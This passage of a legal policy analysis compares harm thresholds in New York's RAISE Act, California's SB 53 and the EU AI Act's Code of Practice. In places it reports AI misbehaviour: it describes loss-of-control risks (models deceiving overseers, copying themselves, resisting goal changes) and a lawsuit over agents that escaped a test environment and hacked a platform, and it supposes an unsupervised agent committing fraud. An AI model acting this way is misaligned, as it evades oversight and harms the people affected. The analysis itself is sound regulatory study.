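This was not critical harm under the original RAISE Act, because 70 is below the threshold of 100. It meets the definition that California wrote and New York later adopted, because 70 is more than 50, the attack was a single incident, and the model gave expert-level help with a chemical weapon. In this respect, the replacement widened New York's definition.

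The amended act's wider definition carries a weaker duty. If tests before release had shown that the model could contribute to this attack, the original act's ban would not have applied, because the harm was too small. Under the amended act, the risk triggers the developer's framework and reporting duties, but the developer may release the model unless its own framework forbids that. If the attack were expected to injure 120 people instead of 70, the original act could have made the release illegal, but the developer's duties under the amended act would stay the same.

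The result changes again if the group attacks three theaters on different nights and seriously injures 40 people in each. The total of 120 passes the original threshold, but under the amended act the developer could argue that these were three incidents, each with fewer than 50 injuries.

A risk assessment will seldom produce a figure as exact as 70. Testers who think an attack could injure 70 people will usually think it could injure 100 on a crowded night, so both definitions would probably apply to the model before release. The difference between the two thresholds matters more after an attack, when the casualties can be counted.

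### From the vote to the amendment

The New York Senate approved the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, after the Assembly passed it, according to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature* (2025). Governor Hochul decided on the bill six months later.

Governor Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) adds that she reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise. They compromised through a "chapter amendment", a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill as passed and legislative leaders agree in return to introduce a second bill with the changes she wants.

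On 19 December 2025 Hochul therefore signed the June text, including "critical harm" and the deployment ban. Legislators introduced the promised changes in January. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) shows that the amendment passed the Assembly on 11 March and went to the governor on 20 March. She signed it on 27 March, which ended the ban.

### Was critical harm ever in force?

The dates in the two acts suggest that "critical harm" had legal effect before New York replaced it, although the amended RAISE Act doesn't start until 1 January 2027.

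The original act became law on 19 December 2025 and was to take effect on the ninetieth day after that, 19 March 2026. The law firm Alston & Bird gave the same effective date in its account of the act, as does a note in Counsel Stack's copy of the state code, *New York § 1424 (Scope)* (2026). Hochul signed the amendment eight days after that date, on 27 March.

The section of the amendment that moves the original act's start to 1 January 2027 took effect immediately, on 27 March. The sections that repeal the old article and insert the new one take effect with the original act, now on 1 January 2027. No clause back-dates the delay to 19 March.

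On a plain reading, "critical harm" was in force in New York for eight days, from 19 to 26 March 2026. The delay has suspended it since then, and it cannot come back into force in January, because the repeal takes effect on the day the suspension ends. Until that day, neither definition is in force in New York.

The eight days probably made no practical difference. Both houses had already passed the replacement, so the attorney general had little reason to sue under the old text. But at least on paper, the ban applied to any large developer with a frontier model operating in New York that week.

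### Summaries that give the wrong law

Many descriptions of the RAISE Act date from before the amendment or mix its versions. Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (9 January 2026) describes the deployment ban as part of the enacted law, which was correct at the time but has been out of date since March. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* also presents the original definitions as current.

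Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law* makes the opposite mistake, describing the text that Hochul signed in December as a revised version when the revision had only been promised. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* wrongly gives the start date as 1 July 2027 instead of 1 January 2027, and includes an audit duty that is in neither the bill that passed nor the amended act.

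The mistake about audits comes from the "A" print. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) correctly describes the end of the ban, but says that the amendment also removed audits and whistleblower protections from the original act. Those provisions were already gone from the "B" print, before the bill passed. The different prints also caused confusion in 2025, when a reader discussing *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the bill on the forum LessWrong, asked another where a quoted definition came from because the version on the Senate's website was different.

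### The arguments over the replacement

Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The objection has some force when applied to the ban, because the act didn't define "unreasonable". A developer would have had to guess how a court would weigh a small chance of mass death against a model's benefits, and would have faced a $10 million penalty if it guessed wrong. SB 53's definition is also vague, but a developer that is unsure whether a risk qualifies can include it in its report.

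Uniformity was the other reason for the change. Critics of the June bill warned that it could slow innovation and fragment national policy, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Eight days before Hochul signed, President Trump issued his order against state AI laws. The order threatened some federal broadband funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. By adopting California's text, New York made it harder to argue that every state was inventing its own rules. The New York Law Journal (2025) also credits technology companies and other interested parties with persuading the governor to soften the bill.

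The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), called the law "nation-leading" and a win over millions of dollars in lobbying by large technology companies. The sponsors had kept some of what they wanted, including the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and penalties for repeat violations that are higher than California's. But Route Fifty's headline called the result "watered down", which is accurate for the deployment duty.

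In IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, a supporter of the June bill said of companies, "We're holding them to even less than what they promised." If so, the ban would have required almost no change from careful developers and would mainly have affected a company that dropped its promises under competitive pressure. Such a company could have rewritten its own framework, but the ban would have remained unless the legislature repealed it.

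Consistency with California's law is a better reason for adopting the new definition than for dropping the ban. New York could have copied California's definition of "catastrophic risk" word for word and still prohibited deployments that created an unreasonable amount of it. Developers would then have run one set of tests for both states. A defender of the change could reply that companies generally release a model in every state at once, so a ban in New York could have delayed releases across the country, while a requirement to produce an extra document would not.

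The amended act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services and lets it consider additional reporting and publication requirements. That authority does not appear to let the office forbid a release, so the legislature would probably have to pass another law to restore the ban.

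## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's definition of systemic risk has no casualty threshold, no damage threshold and no list of weapons or crimes. It turns instead on where a risk comes from, what it could harm and how far it could spread. Article 3(65) of the AI Act, in the text of the European Commission's *Article 3*, sets three conditions:

1. The risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models.
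2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies and products between the model's developer and the people it finally affects.

### Reading the definition

Article 3(2) fills a gap in this wording by defining "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A model with 100 million European users has a significant impact on the market through its reach alone, mostly by providing the service its customers pay for. Under the Article 3(2) definition, that impact is a risk only to the extent that it might cause harm.

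The words "specific to" probably exclude more dangers than any other part of the definition. Only the most advanced models have high-impact capabilities, so a danger that ordinary models also pose may fall outside it. The Act doesn't explain how closely a risk must be tied to those capabilities. Fraudsters can write convincing emails with a small, old model, so email fraud in general is presumably not specific to high-impact capabilities. Fraud using a model that could research a million people and plan a separate scheme against each of them would more plausibly meet the test.

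The standard also changes over time. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls the definition of high-impact capabilities recursive, since it sets the bar at whatever the best models can do at the time. If ten cheaper models acquired a dangerous capability next year, after the best models had advanced further, the danger would, on a literal reading, no longer be specific to the frontier, even though it had become more common.

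Article 1 of the Act helps explain why the definition refers to the EU market alongside public health and fundamental rights. That article lists improving the internal market first among the Act's purposes, ahead of protecting health, safety and rights. The market condition may exclude little in practice, because harm to any of the five interests can itself be the reason for the market impact. But a model that contributed to a disaster wholly outside Europe might not meet it.

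The clearest case under the state laws doesn't fit this definition neatly. Suppose a group uses a model to make a nerve agent and injures 60 people in one railway station. The model's ability to help spreads along the value chain, because every product built on the model might give the same help to someone else, but the attack doesn't. The case therefore qualifies if "risk" means the capability and its possible uses, but perhaps not if it means one attack.

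Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. According to the recital, systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and international discussions have singled out weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as dangers. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so an example in Recital 110 still has to meet the three conditions.

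The Act doesn't define "significant" or set a number of serious injuries at which an impact becomes significant. A provider therefore has to judge whether, for example, forty or sixty serious injuries would be enough.

### Binding duties and a voluntary Code

The duties in Article 55 bind every provider of a covered model, whether or not it has signed the Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's Q&A on the Act, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model passes 10^25 operations or the provider knows that it will.

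A provider can't leave the regulated class by adding safeguards. Good safeguards may make a systemic risk acceptable, but the Commission still regards the model as presenting that risk. To leave the class, the provider has to show that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, or that it would present no systemic risk even with the safeguards removed. The duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument.

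Article 55 gives little detail on how to assess a risk. The Code's Safety and Security chapter supplies that detail. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the chapter over nine months. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, reproduces it in full online as *Safety & Security Chapter*.

A provider may use another method but must explain to the Commission why it is adequate. Meta had already announced that it would not sign the Code when CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research center, analyzed it that July. CSET wrote that signatories would have a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume a company following the Code complies with the Act. That seems to overstate the benefit, because the Code's statement of objectives, as reproduced in Zacherl's (2025) unofficial copy, *Code of Practice*, says that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence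 of compliance".

The difference between the Act and the Code matters most when a company decides whether to release a model. Under the Code, the company may go ahead only if the model's risks are acceptable. Article 55 of the Act does not state this rule explicitly, so a company outside the Code could propose a different way of deciding, though the Commission would probably ask why a model with unacceptable risks was on the market.

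### One risk through the whole process

Suppose a provider is about to release a model that can write and maintain software for days with little supervision. Dozens of software firms plan to build it into coding tools, and banks across the EU will use those tools on the programs that move money between accounts. Early testers notice that when two payments reach an account at the same instant, the model's code sometimes records only one. The usual tests miss this error because payments rarely arrive together in a test.

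This could not be a catastrophic risk under the state laws, even if the resulting failure cost $2 billion, because it involves none of the listed kinds of conduct. The Code still requires the provider to look into it.

The provider first lists candidate risks under the five types in Article 3(65). Signatories must draw on the Code's examples, which include major accidents, concentration of power, sexual abuse material, and risks to critical infrastructure, public mental health, privacy, economic security, the environment and non-human welfare. The provider must also take account of past incidents, information about similar models and any relevant warnings from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A payments failure belongs on the list as a risk to a critical sector and to economic security.

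Next the provider tests each candidate against three "essential characteristics", which restate the conditions in Article 3(65). This candidate easily meets two of them, because a payments failure at several banks would have a significant impact on the EU market and the mistake could spread through dozens of coding tools.

The provider could dispute the remaining condition, that the risk be specific to frontier capabilities, by arguing that older models wrote even more faulty code. But banks let older models suggest only a few lines at a time, and a programmer checked them. Banks would hand over whole programs only because the new model is so capable, and the failure requires both a coding mistake and the absence of a programmer to catch it. The case for keeping the risk on the list is therefore stronger, though nothing in the Code settles the question.

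The Code also lists six "contributing characteristics", which help a provider judge a risk but aren't requirements. They concern whether the risk:

- grows with the model's capabilities
- grows with its reach
- could materialize faster than anyone could respond
- could set off other failures
- would be hard to reverse
- could do damage out of proportion to the number of people or events that caused it

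The payments failure has most of these features. Reversing it might be fairly easy, if the banks keep good backups.

The provider must also consider the sources of the risk. Besides the model's capabilities, the Code lists its tendencies, such as behaving unreliably or inventing facts, and the circumstances of its use, such as how many people use it and how closely they supervise it. In this example, the main sources are the model's unreliability and weak human oversight.

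After identifying the risk, the provider writes one or more scenarios for it. One might describe a payday on which thousands of wage payments disappear at six banks in three countries, the banks suspend transfers while they investigate, and shops can't pay their suppliers.

The provider then analyses the risk. It collects information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as how banks check their software and what earlier outages cost. It also runs evaluations, which in this example would mean giving the model thousands of payment tasks and counting the mistakes. The Code requires some open-ended testing as well, to look for problems nobody predicted. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or the provider has searched and found nobody qualified. For most risks, the Code describes at least 20 business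 days as a suitable time for the testing.

The provider uses this work to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Suppose banks will give the model 10,000 jobs of this kind in a year and it makes the mistake in 1 of every 200, producing 50 faulty programs. If the banks' checks catch nine in ten, 5 go into use. The provider's experts think each faulty program in use has a 1 in 250 chance per year of causing an outage in several countries, so the total chance is about 2 percent. They estimate that a one-day outage would cost €400 million to €800 million.

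Several of these figures are little better than guesses. The Code also allows estimates in words, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". These are sometimes more honest than a made-up percentage, but they are harder for the AI Office to check.

The provider compares the estimate with criteria already set out in its Safety and Security Framework, the EU counterpart of the frontier AI framework in the state laws. Suppose the framework accepts a chance of up to 1 percent a year of a multi-country payments outage. The Code requires a safety margin to allow for errors in testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that stop working. If the provider decides that the true figure could be twice its estimate, the estimate must be below 0.5 percent, so 2 percent is too high.

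The provider therefore can't go ahead yet. It could cancel the release, forbid use of the model in payment systems, or fix the model and assess it again. Suppose it retrains the model until the mistake appears in 1 of every 2,000 jobs. The expected number of faulty programs in use then falls from 5 to 0.5, and the chance of an outage falls to about 0.2 percent. If the provider also finds the model's other systemic risks acceptable, both separately and taken together, it may release the model.

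The provider also has to give the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the decision and describes the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. For example, if banks gave the model 100,000 jobs a year instead of 10,000, the chance of an outage would return to 2 percent. The provider has to monitor the model after release, and if it finds use growing like this, it must update the report and assess the risk again.

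The weak point in this procedure is that the provider chose the 1 percent limit itself, as CSET notes of acceptable risk levels in general. CSET finds some reassurance in the limit being set in advance, because the company then can't adjust it to suit a model it is eager to release. But signatories may update their frameworks. A provider that raised its limit from 1 percent to 3 percent a month before release would have to log the change, explain it and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The provider could still make the change for its own convenience, though doing so would be embarrassing and perhaps open to challenge.

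### The four specified systemic risks

Four risks skip the test of essential characteristics. The Code's drafters had already weighed them against it, and every signatory must include them:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks come from models enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to obtain or much more damaging.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The causes might include a model deceiving its overseers, copying itself or resisting changes to its goals.
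- Cyber offence covers models that enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including by finding weaknesses in software automatically.
- Harmful manipulation means enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations, or of people making high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting.

The first three cover roughly the same ground as California's list of dangerous conduct, though more loosely. They extend to accidents with dangerous materials and to cyberattacks that people direct, and none of them has a minimum number of victims. Harmful manipulation has no counterpart in the state laws at all. (The drafters arrived at these four only after a long dispute about where fundamental rights belonged.)

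A signatory can't drop one of the four risks by arguing that it isn't specific to frontier capabilities, or that its own model is too weak to matter. It can still conclude that the risk is low. A company whose model is poor at chemistry would have to show this through its assessment, which shouldn't take long.

The four also have stricter rules for deciding what is acceptable. For each, the signatory must define measurable "risk tiers" based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. For cyber offence, a company might set one tier at finding known types of flaw in small programs and a higher one at breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. If its next model could break into such a network, the company would have to add a new tier for something worse.

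Signatories also start with tiers for other systemic risks, but they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The provider in the payments example used the yearly chance of an outage, which depends as much on banks as on the model. This flexibility is sensible because there may be no capability to measure. Growing emotional dependence on chatbots, for instance, might depend more on how many lonely people use them, and for how long, than on any new capability of the model.

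But the flexibility makes the remaining risks easier to treat lightly. The AI Office can check whether a model has reached a measurable tier much more easily than whether a provider has kept harm to public debate "within reasonable bounds". Signatories must also forecast when a model will exceed the highest tier that any of their models has reached, but only for risks for which they have defined tiers.

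A sample framework from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, draws mainly on the Code's chapter but describes the hypothetical developer's aim as addressing "potential catastrophic risks". METR warns that the sample may not fully follow the Code, so it is weak evidence of where real companies may focus. Still, a reader could easily conclude from it that the EU and California regulate the same thing.

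### Harms that are broad but not specific to the frontier

Under the EU's definition, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. This requirement considerably narrows a definition that would otherwise seem almost unlimited, because it refers to "fundamental rights" and "society as a whole".

Discrimination is one example. Suppose thousands of employers sort job applications with tools built on a frontier model, and the model marks down applicants over 50. The bias would affect fundamental rights across the EU and spread through many products. But if a small model from 2023 has the same bias, a provider could argue that the risk isn't specific to frontier capabilities and remove it from the list. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, warn that large-scale discrimination and systematic hallucination (confident false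 statements by models) may fall outside the law for this reason.

The Code names non-discrimination among the examples that signatories must draw on when they compile their lists of risks, and discriminatory bias among the possible sources of systemic risk. A provider therefore has to consider the risk from a biased hiring tool. But if it decides that this risk lacks an essential characteristic of systemic risk, the requirements for scenarios, estimates and acceptance criteria no longer apply.

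One answer is that an old bias becomes more dangerous in a more capable model. Employers might never have trusted the 2023 model to reject applicants without human review, just as banks didn't trust older models with whole programs. On this reading, the definition could cover most harms that become serious because people rely on a better model. But the Code's structure counts against such a broad reading. It lists the fact that a risk "increases with model capabilities" as a contributing characteristic, separate from the essential requirement that the risk be specific to those capabilities.

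Another provision is more lenient toward risks that older models already posed. A signatory can skip outside evaluations for a "similarly safe or safer" model, meaning one that scores no higher than a reference model on relevant tests and presents no materially different risk scenarios. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference even if it never went through the Code's process, as long as the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a harm was already common by then, new models can therefore be compared against that existing level of harm.

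Whether these exclusions are a defect depends on what the systemic-risk rules are for. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems cover hiring, though that part has not yet taken effect. If those rules work, the maker of the hiring tool will have to deal with the bias, and the model's provider can concentrate on dangers that nobody else is assessing. But a tool maker often can't fix a fault in a model it didn't train, and may not know that its competitors' products have the same fault.

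### The Digital Services Act

The EU had already used the term "systemic risk" in the Digital Services Act (DSA), its 2022 law on online platforms. The idea came from finance. Carey cites a standard definition by the economists George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott, who described systemic risk as the risk of a breakdown in an entire system rather than in its individual parts. For example, a bank's failure is systemic if it brings down ten other banks. In 2003 the OECD extended the idea to the systems on which societies depend, such as health, transport and telecommunications.

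The Digital Services Act (DSA) applied the concept of systemic risk to social networks, marketplaces and search engines with very large audiences in Europe. The table compares its approach with the AI Act's.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Very large online platforms and search engines | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models |
| Main test for coverage | Number of users in the EU | Computing power used in training, or designation by the Commission |
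| Definition of systemic risk | None | Three conditions in Article 3(65) |
| Risks | Illegal content; fundamental rights; civic discourse and elections; minors and well-being | Effects on five protected interests; the Code adds four specified risks |
| Must the risk be specific to the most advanced technology? | No | Yes |

Both laws cover harm to rights and to public life. The main difference is that the DSA starts from the size of a service's audience, while the AI Act starts from a model's capabilities. A recommendation algorithm that steers millions of teenagers toward videos about starving themselves is a systemic risk under the DSA, even if the technology is old and crude. A language model with ordinary capabilities might not pose a systemic risk under the AI Act, even if it advised as many teenagers to starve themselves in private conversations.

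The AI Act takes some account of a model's audience. Its definition of systemic risk includes "reach", and the Commission can designate a model based on its impact. Carey notes that one indicator is having 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But if the Commission designated a popular, unsophisticated model, the provider would have to assess risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, which the model doesn't have. The Commission could avoid this by treating the model's impact as equivalent to high capabilities, but the definition of high-impact capabilities mentions only capabilities.

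Hacker and colleagues conclude that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They object especially to the Act's focus on the advanced capabilities of a single model, because research on finance has long focused on interactions. Several trading programs without frontier capabilities, each harmless by itself, could all sell in response to one another and crash a market. The Code partly addresses this objection by listing interactions, collusion and conflict among AI systems as possible sources of systemic risk, but the resulting risk must still meet the definition of systemic risk.

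The DSA's list also helps enforcement, because a platform can't easily claim that elections are outside a law that names them. But a list suits platforms better than general-purpose models. The DSA's legislators had watched social networks for well over a decade and knew roughly what went wrong on them. People are still finding new uses for general-purpose models, and the payments failure in the earlier example doesn't fit comfortably into any of the DSA's four categories.

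The two laws can also cover different stages of the same harm. If someone uses a model to fill a large social network with false medical advice, the network may have to address it under the DSA even when the model's provider has no duty to. The DSA creates no such duty for the biased hiring tool, because employers buy it directly rather than through a large platform.

### The case for breadth

In the Code's recitals, signatories accept the precautionary principle, especially for risks that scientists can't yet assess fully for lack of good data. They must also consider what will happen if current trends in adoption and research continue. In the payments example, perhaps only four banks use the model today, but if the provider waited for evidence of an outage, forty banks would already depend on the same code by the time it had that evidence.

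California's legislators began with a few dangers they thought new and grave, whereas the EU's approach makes companies look for dangers that legislators haven't thought of. The weakness of this precautionary approach is that it has no natural stopping point. Almost any change in society is a foreseeable effect of a technology that hundreds of millions of people use, and a company could spend months writing scenarios about each one. The Code tries to limit this work through proportionality, so that minor risks need less scrutiny and paperwork, but this reduces the work on each risk more than it shortens the initial list.

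A stronger argument for a broad definition is that some harms spread through many products. When code written by a model loses a payment, one bank sees one angry customer. A software firm might see five complaints and blame the banks. Only the model's provider is in a position to notice the same mistake in forty places, and only the provider can correct it at the source. A definition limited to single, identifiable disasters would not require the provider to look for such patterns.

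Carey sees a gap in how the law treats this connection between models and products. The model's provider carries the systemic-risk duties, while a company that builds the model into a product has few obligations unless the product counts as high-risk, even though the harm occurs in products. Carey acknowledges that moving the duties to product makers could burden small firms and divide the work of managing one risk among hundreds of companies. The Code narrows the gap by requiring the provider to consider, as far as it can reasonably foresee, the software others will put its model into, but a provider can't foresee every product.

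A broad definition of systemic risk also fits the rest of the AI Act. The Act's purpose, set out in Article 1, includes a high level of protection for health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. If the definition covered only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the strictest rules for general-purpose models would do little to protect most of these.

### The charge of vagueness

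The main scholarly objection is that Article 3(65) doesn't make clear what a provider has to look for, which leaves providers to decide. *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, a summary by the French research group Chair AI Regulation of a 2025 paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, finds the wording unclear and repetitive. The definition uses "high-impact" for the capabilities and "significant impact" for the effect on the market, and the two are easy to confuse. The worry is that a provider could admit that a risk is significant but deny that it is "systemic".

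Carey argues more broadly that legislators didn't know what general-purpose models would do, and used "systemic risk" as a stand-in for that uncertainty. The Act then left much of the work of defining the term to a drafting process in which AI companies took part, and to the companies' own assessments. He expects companies to favor risks that engineers can measure over harms to rights or democracy. He cites as evidence the third draft of the Code, which moved fundamental-rights risks to a list that was optional to consider.

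The final Code addresses part of that criticism by requiring signatories to consider all five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. But a weaker form of Carey's prediction still holds, because the compulsory tiers apply to four risks, and three of those are the kind that technical staff already test for.

Carey also uses the EU's fishing rules to show that a law can build in scientific assumptions that turn out to be wrong. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, on the theory that this would protect stocks. Scientists later doubted the theory, because catching the largest fish left a weaker population to breed. But the example also supports vague definitions, since a rule against depleting fish stocks would not have needed amending when the science changed. Carey acknowledges that detailed rules adapt badly and that open ones leave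 companies unsure what to do.

The Code deals with vagueness mostly through its recital on interpretation. Signatories agree to read every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Where the lists of risks are in doubt, signatories must interpret them in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm and the definition in Article 3(65). This duty is useful because the AI Office could say a provider had breached it by relying on a fine point of grammar to conclude that a likely and severe harm was not "systemic". But the recital gives no further guidance on the harder question of what Article 3(65) itself means.

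In a statement that accompanied the Code, the experts who chaired the drafting said they regard the link to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the definition of systemic risk. They wrote the Safety and Security chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier, to update the computing threshold, and to give providers a quick, reliable way to contest their classification.

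Their concern about the threshold was well founded. The Act's recitals, in the Future of Life Institute's version, say that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. Carey counted around 25 models above 10^25 operations in 2025, and the chairs cited estimates of hundreds within a few years. Most of those models will be well behind the frontier, so the threshold will fit the definition less well.

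The chairs' reading would make the law clearer by strengthening the condition that Hacker and colleagues consider too narrow. Providers would know they could leave out ordinary bias and ordinary falsehoods, but critics who want the definition to be more certain and more protective of rights would get only the certainty. To give them both, legislators would probably have to name particular harms in the Act, as they did in the DSA, and drop the requirement that these harms be specific to the most advanced models.

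California's definition also has undefined terms, but the EU differs in who checks how a company interprets them. Signatories of the Code must send the AI Office their full frameworks and Model Reports and justify their criteria, so an official can challenge a weak definition before anyone is hurt. This depends on having enough officials who understand the reports. The chairs recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and paying well above normal government salaries to recruit them.

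The public will find it harder to check which risks a company has left out. As CSET points out, signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and models no riskier than existing ones are exempt from this requirement. Outsiders may never learn that a company considered discrimination or dependence on chatbots and then removed it from its list of risks.

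The Commission plans to consider formal updates to the Code at least every two years, so the first review would come by about mid-2027. An update could explain how closely a risk must be tied to frontier capabilities, or require measurable criteria for more than four risks. It could not change Article 3(65), which only the EU's legislators can amend.

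## Whether deaths and dollars in a single incident are the right measure

The three state laws set numerical thresholds for harm, while the EU requires only that the impact be "significant". A number is clearer, but it classifies some cases oddly and leaves more to a developer's judgment than it first appears to.

### A number or a judgment

A numerical threshold leaves less room for dispute than a word like "significant". If a poisoning seriously injures 51 people, no lawyer can claim that the toll was too low for SB 53 to apply. Under a law that said "significant" instead, a company and a regulator could disagree about whether 51 injuries were enough, and neither would be plainly wrong.

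SB 53 lists some criteria for a good threshold, though legislators wrote them for the definitions of who must comply. In AGORA's copy, the state's Department of Technology must consider how early a company can tell whether a definition covers it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A computing threshold meets these criteria fairly well because a company can estimate the size of its training run in advance. A casualty threshold meets them only after a disaster, when hospitals and coroners can count the victims. Until then, the developer has to predict the toll, and outsiders have little way to check the prediction.

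Legislators halved the casualty figure during 2025 without any clear public explanation, and 25 or 200 would be about as easy to defend as 50. But a threshold can be arbitrary and still work, as speed limits and voting ages do, because people need to know where the line is.

A better objection is that the gravity of a harm depends on more than the number of victims. A harm that spreads before anyone can respond, or that nobody can undo, is worse than one of the same size that ends when someone switches off a server. The EU's Code lists speed and irreversibility among the features a provider should consider. The state laws have only the single-incident requirement. It is a rough substitute for speed, because harm that arrives all at once leaves no time to react.

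### Three hundred frauds

Suppose an AI agent with no human supervision sends forged invoices to 300 companies, and each pays it $5 million, for a total of $1.5 billion. Theft by false pretense is on SB 53's list of crimes and the stolen money is property, so the remaining question is whether this is one incident or 300.

Counting each victim as a separate incident can't be right, because no incident could then injure more than 50 people, and the casualty threshold would be meaningless.

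Counting by model can't be right either. All the frauds a model commits share a cause, because they all stem from how its developer trained it. But if sharing that cause made them one incident, everything the model ever did would be one incident, and the word "single" would not limit which of the model's harms could be added together.

That leaves something in between, such as one launch of the agent or one burst of activity. If the agent sent all 300 invoices over a weekend, a court could easily call it a single incident. If 300 unrelated customers each ran a separate copy, and each copy independently found the same trick during the year, a court would probably find 300 incidents.

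The difficult case is one agent that works through the companies at about six a week for a year. That is clearly one scheme, but legislators deleted the word "scheme" from the bill before passing it, and the developer's lawyers would point this out. To cover this case, a drafter could write "set of closely linked incidents", a phrase used in press coverage of SB 1047.

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on what "single incident" means in SB 53. The law has been in force only since January 2026, and only California's attorney general can sue for its penalties.

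The nearest thing to official usage of "incident" comes from a lawsuit that cites other laws. In November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July attack in which the company's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats coordinated actions by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days as one attack. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

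Bonta's office therefore seems to count by episode, rather than by agent or by day. That would favor treating the weekend fraud as one incident, though Bonta wasn't interpreting SB 53 and a court needn't follow his usage. The Office of Emergency Services may soon have to decide more precisely what counts as one incident, because from January 2027 it must produce a yearly report with aggregated information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed.

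### What counts as property

SB 53 covers damage to or loss of property, "tangible or intangible". That clearly includes stolen money, but a sale that never happened isn't obviously property of either kind. For example, if a model's cyberattack closes a port for four days, importers might lose $1.3 billion in sales even though the attack doesn't break, steal or erase anything they own.

Copied secrets are even harder to classify. Suppose a model breaks into a drug company and publishes research worth $2 billion. The company still has its files, but they have lost most of their value. The word "intangible" suggests that this loss should count. But the exclusion of lost equity value shows that legislators didn't want every fall in value to count, so a court could reasonably rule either way.

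Dollar totals also give more weight to rich victims. If a cyberattack on a gas network burns down 1,100 houses worth $1 million each, the damage passes the threshold. Where houses are worth $100,000, the same kind of attack would have to destroy more than 10,000 of them.

The statute doesn't adjust the $1 billion for inflation. If inflation is 3 percent a year, $1 billion in 2036 would buy what about $744 million buys in 2026. The financial threshold will therefore slowly become easier to reach unless legislators raise it, while the casualty threshold stays the same.

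### Forty deaths a month

Criminals who don't know one another could use the same model to attack hospitals, each launching it and then leaving it to work alone. If the attacks shut down ten hospitals a month, and each shutdown killed about four people, mostly patients whose ambulances had to drive farther, 480 people would die in a year. That is more than nine times SB 53's figure, but no single attack would come near it. The broader wording in the July 2025 draft wouldn't have covered these attacks either, because unconnected criminals have no common scheme.

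The table shows how this case and the frauds would probably come out under the different definitions.

| Case | SB 53 as enacted | SB 53 draft of July 2025 | Original RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent defrauds 300 firms in a weekend | Probably covered | Covered | Covered | Covered if the risk is specific to frontier capabilities |
| One agent defrauds 300 firms over a year | Doubtful | Covered as a scheme | Covered | Same as above |
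| Unconnected attacks on hospitals kill 480 people in a year | Not covered as separate attacks | Not covered as separate attacks | Possibly covered, subject to the rule on harm by other people | Signatories must assess cyber offence, with no minimum toll |

The best defense of the single-incident requirement is that slow harms give people time to act. After the first few attacks, hospitals can repair the weakness, the developer can block the requests and the police can look for the criminals. An attack that killed 480 people in one night would leave no time for these responses, so it makes sense to require more preparation for it.

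SB 53's closing provisions also make its duties additional to those under existing law. The caption of Bonta's complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, neither of which requires 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. But such lawsuits usually come after the harm, and they don't make other developers test for the danger beforehand.

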